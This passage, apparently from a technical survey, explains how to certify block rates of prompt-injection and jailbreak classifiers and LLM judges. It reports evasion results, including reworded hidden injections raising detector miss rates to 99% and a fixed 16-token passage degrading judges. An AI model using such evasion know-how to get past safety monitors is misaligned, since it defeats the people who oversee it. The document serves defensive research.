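Taking the running maximum of the average loss, instead of each input's loss, is less drastic. In the table of allowed inputs, the share at a threshold of 0.45 would become 20%, because the share reaches 20% at 0.25. The developer with a 15% limit would then reject 0.45, even though the original share there is within the limit. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) point out in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that this version has a guarantee only as the sample size goes to infinity, whereas the version that changes each input's loss is valid for samples of any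 size.

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, leave the loss alone and treat every setting as a separate hypothesis. The developer lists the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, the hypothesis to disprove is that its missed-attack rate exceeds α. If the candidate misses *j* of *n* attacks, the evidence against that hypothesis is the p-value

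P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *j*),

the chance that a candidate missing exactly 5% of attacks would do at least this well. The developer then certifies the candidates whose p-values are low enough, using a test that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad candidate at or below δ. Since all the certified candidates are then safe together, the developer can choose the one with the fewest false positives, even on the same data.

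The simplest such test is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. The table shows how demanding this correction is for a 95% block rate and 95% confidence.

| Candidates | Failure probability for each | Attacks needed if a candidate misses none | Misses allowed in 200 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 5 | 1% | 90 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 117 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 | 1 |
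| 1,000 | 0.005% | 194 | 0 |

With 20 candidates, the minimum rises from 59 attacks to 117. It grows slowly after that, so the developer in the running example could still certify one of 1,000 candidates, but only if that candidate missed none of the 200 attacks.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The developer orders the candidates in advance, from most to least likely to be safe, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. To certify any bad candidate, the procedure must certify the first bad one in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. The sweep relies on the same argument, but its order comes from monotonicity rather than the developer's choice. The minimum stays at 59 attacks. A poor order doesn't weaken the guarantee, but if the first candidate fails, the developer can't certify any of the others, however good they are. To reduce that risk,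 the developer can start at several places in the order and divide δ among them, though using five starting points would raise the minimum to 90 attacks.

Kotte uses fixed-sequence testing to choose a confidence threshold for language-model outputs, testing a grid of 200 thresholds from the strictest down. Few outputs pass the strictest thresholds, and a handful of correct answers is weak evidence, so the scan includes only thresholds that at least 20 outputs pass. A developer who wants to limit attacks to 5% of allowed inputs would have to start at a threshold that allows at least 59 inputs in the sample. With fewer, the scan would stop at its first step even if none of them were attacks.

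*Learn then Test* also covers systems that must satisfy several limits at once, such as a maximum missed-attack rate and a maximum false-positive rate. The p-value for a candidate is the largest of its p-values for the separate limits, and needs no further correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with two thresholds, one for rejecting images unlike the training data and one for controlling how many possible labels to return. The system could reject at most 5% of ordinary images and omit the right label for at most 1% of those it accepted. Each threshold had 1,001 candidate values, which gave about a million pairs.

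They assigned δ to the most promising pairs, rather than dividing it equally among all of them, and whenever a pair was certified they passed its share to neighbouring pairs. With δ at 10% and 8,000 calibration images, this method broke a limit in about 10% of 1,000 random splits, so it was barely more conservative than δ required. They also tested a bound that holds for every setting at once, which performed quite poorly in practice because it guarantees more than the developer needs.

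### Average guarantees without monotonicity

Conformal risk control, which limits the average missed-attack rate, can fail badly if it searches settings that have no order. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse an example from the method's original paper. Suppose some bad settings each miss 8% of attacks, with independent misses, and one safe setting blocks every attack. With a 5% target and 200 calibration attacks, the rule accepts any setting that misses at most nine. Each bad setting has a 3.7% chance of being accepted, and the rule uses the safe setting only if no bad one is accepted.

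| Bad settings | Chance of choosing a bad one | Average missed-attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 53% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 98% | 7.8% |

With 20 bad settings, the rule chooses a bad one more than half the time, but the average is still below 5%. With 100, even the average exceeds the target.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the damage is limited if the number of settings, *m*, is small enough for the sample. They assume that the examples are independent draws, that the loss lies between 0 and a known maximum (1 for missed attacks), and that the most cautious setting has a true average loss of at most α. The average loss at the chosen setting is then at most α + *D*, where

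*D* = √(ln(2*m*)/(2*n*)) + 1/(2√(2*n* ln(2*m*))).

To restore a limit of α, the developer runs the rule with a stricter target of α − *D*, which the most cautious setting must also meet. For 20 settings and 200 attacks, *D* is 10.9 percentage points, more than twice the 5% limit. The developer would need more than 950 attacks for α − *D* to be positive. Learn-then-Test with the Bonferroni correction gives a stronger guarantee with 117 attacks because it uses the exact binomial distribution, whereas *D* comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible variance.

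Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess can't in general shrink faster than √(ln *m*/*n*) for this rule. This limit applies only to the way conformal risk control chooses a setting, so it doesn't rule out better methods.

The correction was tested on an object detector, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. The test used a target loss of 0.33, 2,500 calibration images and 200 settings. Across 3,000 random splits, the test loss exceeded the target 48% of the time without the correction and about 1% of the time with it. Taking the running maximum of each image's loss instead reduced the 48% to 2%, but the detector then returned an average of 12.6 objects per image, compared with 8.7 with the correction. The 48% is consistent with the original method's guarantee, which covers only the average loss. The correction's own guarantee did not apply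 in this test, because *D* was about 0.04, so the most cautious setting needed a loss of at most 0.29, and its measured loss was about 0.32.

Angelopoulos instead bases the guarantee on how much the chosen setting depends on any one example. A method's leave-one-out loss is its loss on one example when the setting is chosen from the others. The method is β-stable if the average leave-one-out loss is at most β higher than the average loss of a reference method that uses all the data. If the reference method keeps its average loss at or below α − β, the actual method keeps its average loss on new examples at or below α. For a monotone loss, β is zero, which recovers ordinary conformal risk control.

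For selective classification, β is at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*]/(*n* + 1), where *K* is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the sorted scores when one example is left out, and E[*K*] is its average. With 200 examples and α at 5%, an average move of one place takes 0.9 percentage points from the allowance, and an average move of five places takes 4.7, which leaves almost nothing. The score must therefore rank inputs well enough that the error rate crosses its limit cleanly instead of hovering around it.

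In a test with 1,000 calibration photographs and a 90% accuracy target, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. The uncorrected method fell just short of 90%, the corrected one was slightly above it, and Learn-then-Test was much more conservative, as a high-probability guarantee has to be. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data but leaves a proof that this is reliable to future work, so a developer who needs to defend a certificate can't yet treat the correction as proven.

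### Choosing among prompts instead of thresholds

For guardrails that return only a verdict, Jawad and colleagues choose among different prompts for the judging model. These prompts have no natural order. Adding a sentence to one may make the model block additional attacks but miss others it used to catch, so sweeping through the prompts doesn't work.

The simpler procedure, CPS, is Learn-then-Test with the Bonferroni correction. An automatic prompt optimiser generates 20 prompts using only training data. The developer then runs each prompt on a separate set of attacks, calculates its Clopper-Pearson bound with a failure probability of δ/20, and keeps the prompts whose bounds are at most α. The developer uses whichever of these prompts lets through the most legitimate inputs.

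CPS can't succeed if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. CRISP, the other procedure, keeps writing new ones. In each of 20 rounds, it rewrites a certified prompt to allow more legitimate inputs and an uncertified one to catch more attacks. Each new prompt depends on the certification results of earlier ones, so a correction for a list of prompts fixed in advance isn't valid for CRISP.

CRISP therefore limits how much information the search gets from the certification attacks. It first calculates a bound from the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is above α. Otherwise it also calculates a bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, CRISP reports only that bound, so the certification attacks reveal only that the check passed. If not, CRISP reports a rounded certification rate plus a safety margin and counts a failure. The failure probability allowed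 for each check shrinks as checks and failures accumulate. Because every answer is either a pass or one of a limited number of rounded values, someone who hasn't seen the certification data could in principle list every prompt the search might propose. The failure probabilities along all these paths add up to at most δ.

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures with δ set to 10% on four data sets. BIPIA contains documents with hidden instructions, and Deepset contains direct prompt injections and jailbreaks. The other two test whether a model's reply leaks its confidential instructions or someone's private information. The table shows the BIPIA results on 294 attacks and 303 legitimate documents that neither procedure had used.

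| Judging model | Target miss rate | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: legitimate inputs allowed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: legitimate inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | no prompt | no prompt | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | no prompt | no prompt | 14% | 85% |
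| GPT-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified prompt met its target on the test data, here and on the other three data sets. The original hand-written prompt missed 60% of the BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o-mini and 38% with GPT-5.4-mini. Across the two prompt-injection data sets, CPS failed to certify any prompt in four of 12 settings, while CRISP certified one in all 12. But at the 10% target with GPT-4o-mini, CRISP allowed only 58% of legitimate documents, compared with 84% for CPS.

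Two of the four failures were on Deepset at the 10% target, where only 149 attacks were available for certification. With 20 candidate prompts, each could miss at most five of those attacks, compared with nine for a single prompt chosen in advance.

The separate test splits are weak evidence for the guarantee, since each procedure ran only once per setting and the Deepset test had only 55 attacks. Jawad and colleagues therefore repeated CRISP on 50 random re-splits of BIPIA. At a 20% target, CRISP found a certifiable prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 met the target on test data. At a 30% target, all 50 did. The guarantee required only 90%. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the targets allowed, so the procedure is conservative and blocks some legitimate traffic it could have let through. The re-splits share many of the same examples, so they are not independent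 trials.

All of these targets are looser than the 5% miss rate in the running example. With 20 prompts and 200 attacks, the developer in that example could certify a prompt only if it missed at most two attacks. BIPIA had more attacks for certification (903).

Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker send up to 100 altered versions of each attack, which the guarantee doesn't cover. CRISP's prompt for the 10% target let at least one version through for no more than 7% of attacks. For prompts from two optimisers that didn't limit missed attacks, the figure reached 80%. If misses were independent, a prompt that misses 2% of attacks would fail 87% of the time over 100 attempts, so its misses must be concentrated in a few attacks. But the test used only 30 attacks, so 7% is only two of them, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 20%. The altered versions also came from a fixed list shared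 by all the prompts, so the test measures the effect of repetition but not of attackers who change their approach after a block.

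## Does the block rate hold against new attacks and attackers who adapt?

The guarantee covers future attacks only if they are exchangeable with the calibration attacks or, for the order-statistic rule, if both are independent draws from the same distribution. A new technique doesn't by itself break either assumption. If 2% of the calibration attacks use techniques absent from the classifier's training data, and 2% of next year's attacks do too, the guarantee still holds. It fails when the mix of attacks changes, or when attackers choose their attacks based on the classifier's responses.

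An attacker who can see which attempts the system blocks will choose attacks that score low. Suppose he tries ten versions of an attack and keeps one that gets through. Even if each version is exchangeable with the calibration attacks, the one he keeps is not, because he selected it for its low score. He can then reuse it or pass it on. Attackers who adapt have defeated many published defences, and *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) describes an arms race between papers proposing attacks and papers proposing defences.

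### How far the missed-attack rate can rise

A common measure of how much two distributions differ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, suppose three attack families that don't overlap make up 50%, 30% and 20% of attacks. If the shares change to 40%, 30% and 30% while the mix of attacks within each family stays the same, the distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, or 0.10.

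The probability that an attack scores below the threshold can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new attacks, so the expected missed-attack rate on the new attacks is at most α plus that distance. If α is 5% and the distance is 0.10, the classifier could miss up to 15% of attacks on average. The order-statistic rule's guarantee weakens in the same way, so the developer in the running example could be 95% confident only that the classifier blocks at least 85% of the new attacks. The worst case occurs if attackers replace a tenth of their attacks, all of which the classifier blocked, with attacks that it misses.

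*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound, in which every calibration attack may come from a different distribution. If the attacks are independent and each comes from a distribution at distance *d* from that of the next attack, each contributes at most 2*d* − *d*² to an average over the sample. When *d* is 0.10 for all 200 calibration attacks, the limit is about 24%, compared with 15% under the simpler bound, which is tighter because it assumes that the calibration attacks share one distribution.

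Both limits can be far too pessimistic. Only changes in the scores matter, and Barber and colleagues point out that the distance between scores is never larger than the distance between the inputs. But even the distance between scores includes changes that have no effect on blocking. If a logging system began to record scores to three decimal places instead of two, the total variation distance would be about 0.9, although hardly any attack would cross the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the shares of the two distributions below any single value. In one of its examples, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound can establish 90% coverage, while the total variation bound can't at any setting.

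Estimating either distance takes a sample of the new attacks, and a developer who had that sample could calibrate on it directly. The developer therefore has to assume a distance to next year's attacks, but can calculate how large a distance a threshold can tolerate. For example, a threshold that misses at most 2% of today's attacks stays within a 5% limit as long as the distance is no more than 0.03.

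### Screening DNA orders for unfamiliar toxins

Companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of known hazards. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested whether a threshold set by conformal risk control would still catch toxins from a biological family that the screening system had not seen. The data were 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database. Hasan left out one of ten families at a time, including pit vipers, scorpions and cone snails, and used the remaining toxins to train the system and set its threshold.

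The system combines three signals. The first measures how many short fragments a protein's sequence shares with known toxins. For the second, five language models estimate the protein's hazard from its database description. The third uses a numerical representation of the text to measure how similar that description is to those of known toxins. Hasan recalculated the first and third signals for every family so that the omitted toxins could not serve as reference examples for themselves.

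With α at 5%, these were the average results over the ten families:

| Signals used | Toxins missed | Harmless proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity | 0% | 100% |
| Language models | 0% | 1.75% |
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Language models and descriptions | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

Sequence similarity can't identify toxins from an unfamiliar family, so the only threshold that met the target flagged everything. The combined system missed none of the 138 toxins in the ten tests, but each test was small. Zero misses among five wolf-spider toxins is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 45%, and zero misses among 29 pit-viper toxins is consistent with a rate of up to 10%.

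The proven limits are much weaker than these results. Hasan estimated the total variation distance between calibration and test scores at 0.19 to 0.44, so adding the 5% target gives ceilings of 24% to 49%. These ceilings are not guaranteed, because Hasan computed the distances from 50-bin histograms and says they only approximate the quantity in the theorem. Some of the distance is probably noise from small samples, since the largest test family had the smallest distance and the smallest had the largest.

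Each threshold was calibrated on 51 to 58 toxins, about 55 on average, so the lowest target the method can certify is 1.77%. A target of 0.1% would need 999 calibration toxins. The full database has about 6,000 reviewed toxins, enough to leave about 1,800 for each calibration. Hasan concludes that the obstacle to certified screening is calibration data, not algorithms. More data would lower the minimum target, but adding toxins from known families would not necessarily reduce the distance to an unknown family. At the smallest distance measured, a 0.1% target would still come with a ceiling of about 19%.

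The test was also easier than real screening in some ways. The language models' instructions name examples such as ricin, which may have given the models hints about an omitted family. The models also read each protein's database keywords, and one of that database's keywords defines what counts as a toxin. A customer trying to evade screening would choose how to describe the protein, but Hasan leaves deliberate evasion out of scope.

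### Prompt-injection detectors under attack shift

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested what happens when a threshold stays fixed while the type of attack changes. It covered three published prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. The fourth detector was Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model asked whether a text contained an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold to block 1% of ordinary prompts, then applied it unchanged to other inputs. The first column of results below is for attacks from the same collection as those ordinary prompts.

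| Detector | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmful content hidden in documents, missed | Task changes hidden in documents, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 8% | 47% | 81% |

These thresholds came from a false-positive target, so the high miss rates in the first column don't contradict any guarantee on the block rate. At a fixed threshold, the language model's miss rate rises by 49 percentage points between direct injections and hidden task changes. The total variation distance between the two attack distributions must be at least that large, apart from sampling error. If the developer had certified a 5% miss rate on direct injections, the upper bound on the miss rate for hidden task changes would be at least 54%.

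The miss rate can also fall when attacks change, as it does for jailbreaks. Biswas trained a program that could tell direct injections from each of the other three types almost perfectly by their text. By that measure, jailbreaks differed from direct injections as much as hidden injections did, yet the detectors caught most of the jailbreaks. How different new attacks look is therefore a poor predictor of how many the detectors will miss.

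Resetting the threshold helps only if the scores still separate attacks from legitimate inputs. When Biswas reset it to block 1% of ordinary documents, the three dedicated detectors missed 68% to 100% of the hidden injections. For hidden task changes, the detectors' areas under the ROC curve were 0.42 to 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A threshold low enough to block 95% of these attacks would therefore block most ordinary documents too. The language model still had an area of 0.91, so Biswas attributes its misses to where the threshold was set.

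The fixed thresholds also blocked too many legitimate inputs. ProtectAI-v2 blocked 40% of harmless documents instead of 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues use the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on a new kind of traffic.

The dedicated detectors gave the attacks they missed average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007. Biswas calls this confident failure, but any missed attack had to score close to zero because the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. With scores this low, sending borderline inputs to a human reviewer would still catch few of these attacks. Many of the missed attacks also worked. Two small language models followed about 41% and 43% of the hidden instructions, with no clear difference between those the detectors caught and those they missed.

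All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Biswas then had a program reword 91 of the hidden injections to lower their scores, which raised the miss rate from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and from 65% to 87% for ProtectAI-v2. The rewording also reduced the share of attacks that worked on the smaller target model from 38% to 15% or 20%, depending on the detector. About one in six attacks both got past the detector and worked. A more persistent attacker would presumably do better, since the program made only four attempts at each rewording.

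### Testing on whole families that the system has not seen

A developer can estimate performance on new techniques by keeping entire attack families out of both training and calibration, then testing the fixed classifier and threshold on them. If 20 families are held out and the next family to appear is exchangeable with them, its measured miss rate has at most a 1-in-21 chance (just under 5%) of exceeding the highest of the 20. That highest rate may be a loose limit, but it applies to new families, which an ordinary calibration set doesn't cover.

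Using attack families instead of single attacks still assumes that new families will resemble past ones, and attackers can break that assumption. They often invent a new technique because the system blocks the old ones, so the next family may be harder to catch than a typical past one. Rahman and colleagues made their test harder by selecting the hardest-to-detect successful injections from families the system had not seen. A fixed threshold meant to let through at most 2% of attacks on fields such as an email's recipient let through 3.6% to 6.5%, while thresholds calibrated separately for each kind of field let none through. However, the test only selected from existing injections, and an attacker who can keep writing new ones is harder to stop.

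The developer can also watch for new families of attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses the attacked model's internal representations to compare incoming jailbreaks with each known source. For every source, it calculates a conformal p-value, which is low when a jailbreak looks unusual compared with that source's calibration examples. If incoming jailbreaks fit none of the sources, the old calibration may no longer apply, but this method doesn't provide a new threshold.

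### Reweighting the calibration attacks

If the developer knows how the mix of attacks has changed, they can weight the calibration attacks to match the new mix. Each attack's weight is the ratio of its probability in future to its probability in the calibration set. Suppose the 200 calibration attacks are split equally between two families, and future attacks will be 90% from the first and 10% from the second. Each attack from the first family then has a weight of 1.8, and each from the second has a weight of 0.2. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to about 122.

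Weighting calibration attacks by these ratios can't help with an attack family that has none, because there is nothing to weight. Aldirawi and colleagues say that large ratios may also require larger samples. If the developer has to estimate the ratios, a guarantee must account for errors in those estimates. According to Barber and colleagues, an earlier method that weights examples by such ratios loses its guarantee if the assumed ratios are wrong, even when nothing has changed.

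One version of conformal prediction uses weights that the developer fixes in advance, for example giving older attacks less weight. If the attacks are exchangeable, it keeps the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for long periods, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

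Suppose each of the 200 attacks counts for 4% less than the one after it. Suppose also that the distance from the next attack's distribution grows by 0.001 with each step back in time, reaching 0.2 for the oldest. With equal weights, the general bound on the average missed-attack rate is 5% plus 18.7 percentage points. The declining weights reduce it to 5% plus 4.7 points. They also make the effective sample much smaller, since the 200 weights add up to only 24. To meet the 5% target, the threshold has to catch all of the 33 most recent attacks, so the system will block more legitimate requests. Weighting by age suits gradual change but doesn't protect against techniques that haven't appeared yet.

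### Adding a margin for a bounded attacker

Ray considers an attacker who can alter what the classifier reads, but only within a set limit, such as a maximum number of added tokens. The attacker may know the classifier and its threshold. Let η be the largest amount by which such changes can raise the missed-attack rate at any threshold. If a developer calibrates on unaltered attacks with a target of α − η, the average missed-attack rate on altered attacks stays at or below α. The same subtraction works for the high-probability guarantee. When a goal covers several steps, η must be smaller than each step's share of the permitted risk.

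In the running example, a margin of two percentage points lowers the target miss rate from 5% to 3%. The order-statistic rule then allows one miss among the 200 calibration attacks instead of four, and the threshold falls from 0.21 to 0.09. With 200 attacks, the largest margin the developer can use is about 3.5 points, and the threshold must then block every calibration attack.

η is hard to establish because testing particular alterations gives only a lower bound, and the guarantee needs an upper bound that covers every permitted alteration. Ray added one fixed 16-token passage to the text that each of 11 judging models read. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the models. For those models, η is almost certainly larger than the whole 5% allowance, so the correction can't be used. η might be smaller at a lower threshold, but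 Ray did not measure it there.

Ray also reports that, even without an attacker, a 5% target led all 23 judging models tested to block everything. This happened because each split left only about 17 of the 35 violations for calibration, and conformal risk control needs at least 19 for a 5% target.

### Randomising the threshold

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can aim just below it. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014), a study of intrusion detection, proposes choosing the threshold at random from a planned distribution. In its example, an attacker guesses passwords, and guessing faster brings more reward but is easier to detect. With a fixed threshold, the attacker guesses at the highest speed that escapes detection. If the threshold varies, the attacker will sometimes be caught at that speed and may do better by slowing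 down.

Randomising the threshold can be modelled as a game between a defender, who incurs losses from false alarms and missed attacks, and an attacker, who weighs the reward of an undetected attack against the penalty for getting caught. When the attacker knew the defender's probabilities but not the threshold in use, randomising cut the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20%, and by 15% on average, compared with the best fixed threshold. In the password example, it cut the attack's intensity by more than half, but the defender had to use a threshold with a false-positive rate of almost 80% about 13.5% of the time. That may be tolerable when a flag leads to an inspection, but it would be hard to accept in a system that blocks users' requests.

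Roussillon and Loiseau extend this approach to a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants and has only probabilities for several types of attacker, each with its own gains and losses. They show that the best defence in their model is again a random threshold, applied to a function built from the attackers' possible gains. This defence maximises the defender's average result against the worst attacks these types could choose, so it requires a reasonable description of the attackers' aims but doesn't require future attacks to resemble past ones.

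Both models minimise expected loss and don't guarantee a block rate. The developer can pursue both goals by drawing the threshold only from values at or below the certified one (0.21 in the running example). The block rate on attacks like those in the calibration set then stays at its certified level or rises, and false positives also stay the same or rise. Randomising works only if evasion has a downside for the attacker, as in Biswas's test, where rewording made attacks less effective. An attacker who can retry without penalty would wait for a high threshold, so bans or other penalties are an important part of this defence.

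### Recalibrating as new attacks arrive

The developer can label new attacks as they appear and set the threshold again. Rahman and colleagues compared fixed and recalibrated thresholds for an AI agent's tool calls. A threshold set on attacks that copied text word for word let through 4.8% of violations on average, and 60% in the worst case, when attacks no longer copied the text exactly. Recalibrated thresholds let through at most 0.06%. In another test, they gradually made the detector noisier. With a fixed threshold, the share of violations let through rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, past the 2% limit, while repeated recalibration kept it between 0.1% and 0.5%.

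In the same test, fixed thresholds for each kind of field stayed within 2% until the total variation distance reached about 0.41. The bound at that distance was 43%, so it was very conservative in this case. It is less surprising that recalibration worked, because the new thresholds came from examples of the changed conditions, which a developer gets only after the attacks have begun.

Each recalibration is another chance to set a bad threshold. If the developer certifies a new threshold every month at 95% confidence, using fresh attacks, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 thresholds misses the target could be as high as 46%. The Bonferroni correction limits that chance to 5% for the whole year, but certifying a 95% block rate then takes at least 107 attacks a month instead of 59, and with 200 attacks the threshold can miss only two instead of four. If the developer would rather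 update after every new attack, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that stays valid as calibration data accumulate. The guarantee also covers a changed distribution, if the developer knows the correct weights.

Repeated checks of whether a threshold still works also need a correction, because otherwise a run of bad luck will eventually look like a real decline. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) explains that a simple correction for the number of checks is too conservative, because successive checks share much of their data. It proposes sequential tests, which accumulate evidence over time and limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

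One such test, for a 5% limit on missed attacks, starts with the number 1. The developer multiplies it by 3 for every missed attack and by 0.895 (0.85/0.95) for every blocked one. If the true miss rate is 5% or less, the number is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks it. If the rate has risen to 15%, the number reaches 20 after about 50 attacks on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's average error since release with its error under the original conditions, and it also limits false alarms.

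These tests need a random sample of attacks that includes the ones the classifier missed, and the developer has to audit unflagged traffic to find those. If no alarm sounds, the block rate may still have fallen below the target, because the sample may be too small to reveal a decline. In the example, seven or eight of the 50 sampled attacks will have got through by the time the alarm sounds, along with any others outside the sample. The developer can lower the threshold at once, but needs at least 59 of the new attacks to calibrate on before certifying a 95% block rate against them.

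## How many legitimate requests does the target block, and how have developers chosen?

Suppose that a million requests reach a classifier and 100 of them are attacks. If the classifier blocks 95% of attacks and has a 0.1% false-positive rate, it blocks 95 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate requests. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are attacks, is only 8.7%. Precision is this low despite the low false-positive rate because legitimate requests outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one.

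If π is the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), *b* the block rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the precision is

π*b* / (π*b* + (1 − π)*f*).

| Attacks per million requests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

With 100 attacks per million requests, about ten in eleven blocked requests will be legitimate, so a block does not prove bad intent. For half of the blocked requests to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0095%.

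Developers rarely know the base rate of attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates a related rate. It reports that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. This rate counts bad replies rather than attacks, but it is close to the one in 10,000 assumed here. OpenAI took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. It warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. At this base rate, a labeller that finds 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other replies would report about 12 times as many violations as there are.

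### What a cautious threshold costs

The block rate in the example was exactly 95%, but a developer with few labelled attacks has to aim higher. We can estimate how many more legitimate requests this would block by assuming that legitimate scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and attack scores follow one with mean 4.74, both with a standard deviation of 1. These values give a false-positive rate of 0.1% at a 95% block rate.

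| Block rate | False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked per million | Precision with 100 attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.03% | 280 | 25% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 97.5% | 0.28% | 2,800 | 3.4% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 8,000 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Raising the target from 95% to 97.5% blocks 2.5 more attacks per million requests and about 1,800 more legitimate requests, or roughly 700 for each extra attack. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% blocks about 47,000 more legitimate requests for each extra attack. A goal that covers 100 attempts by the same attacker requires a target of about 99.9%, at which this classifier would block one legitimate request in 20.

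The developer in the running example blocks some legitimate requests only because labelled attacks are scarce. With 200 labelled attacks, the order-statistic rule misses 2.5% of attacks on average, and a threshold with that miss rate blocks 2,800 legitimate requests per million. With 59, the average miss rate is 1.7% and the threshold blocks 4,600 per million. With 1,000, the average miss rate is 3.9% and the threshold blocks 1,500 per million. Labelling another 800 attacks would therefore spare about 1,300 legitimate requests per million, a benefit the developer can weigh against the cost of labelling.

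### Neyman-Pearson ROC bands

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, so the developer has to measure both error rates, and both measurements are uncertain. An ordinary ROC curve shows only the sample rates. Tong and colleagues propose a version that also shows the uncertainty, called the Neyman-Pearson ROC band.

To draw one, the developer keeps some legitimate requests out of training, as well as the calibration attacks. The developer then treats each calibration attack's score as a possible threshold and draws a vertical line for it. The line's horizontal position is the Clopper-Pearson bound on the missed-attack rate, and its ends are the lower and upper confidence limits on the share of legitimate requests allowed. Joining the lower ends and the upper ends produces two stepped curves, with the band between them.

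The table below gives four of these lines for the running example, with exact binomial limits at 95% confidence. The developer has tested 10,000 legitimate requests, and the numbers blocked are invented. The last column gives false-positive rates, which are one minus the shares allowed.

| Threshold | Calibration attacks missed | Certified block rate | Legitimate requests blocked, of 10,000 | Range for the false-positive rate |
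|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10 | 91.7% | 9 | 0.05% to 0.16% |
| 0.21 | 4 | 95.5% | 28 | 0.20% to 0.38% |
| 0.09 | 1 | 97.6% | 80 | 0.66% to 0.96% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 98.5% | 155 | 1.35% to 1.77% |

If the developer can accept a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the certified threshold of 0.21 is good enough, because the whole range for its false-positive rate lies below that limit. If the limit is 0.1%, the threshold fails, because the whole range lies above it. A limit of 0.35% falls inside the range, so the developer can't tell from these data whether the threshold meets it. Testing the classifier on more legitimate traffic, which is easy to collect, can settle the question. If it blocked 280 of 100,000 requests, the range would shrink to between 0.25% and 0.31%, which is below the limit.

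Bands also help choose between classifiers. One classifier is better at a given target if its lower curve is above the other's upper curve there. In a simulation by Tong and colleagues, the better of two classifiers depended on the target. On their data from neuroblastoma patients, the bands of two methods overlapped at every target, so neither was clearly better.

Tong and colleagues also use the band to choose the target. For their predictions of state-led mass killings, they suggest limiting missed cases to 20%, at 90% confidence, if political scientists can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. This use needs care because the band holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ at any one target, but not at all targets simultaneously. It is safer to draw the band with attacks left over from development, pick the target from it, and then certify a threshold on the 200 calibration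 attacks.

### When no threshold meets both limits

Suppose the developer needs a 95% block rate and a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.21, the classifier blocks too many legitimate requests, but if the developer raises the threshold to any higher calibration score, they can no longer certify a 95% block rate. The developer then has to find out whether the cause is the classifier or the shortage of labelled attacks.

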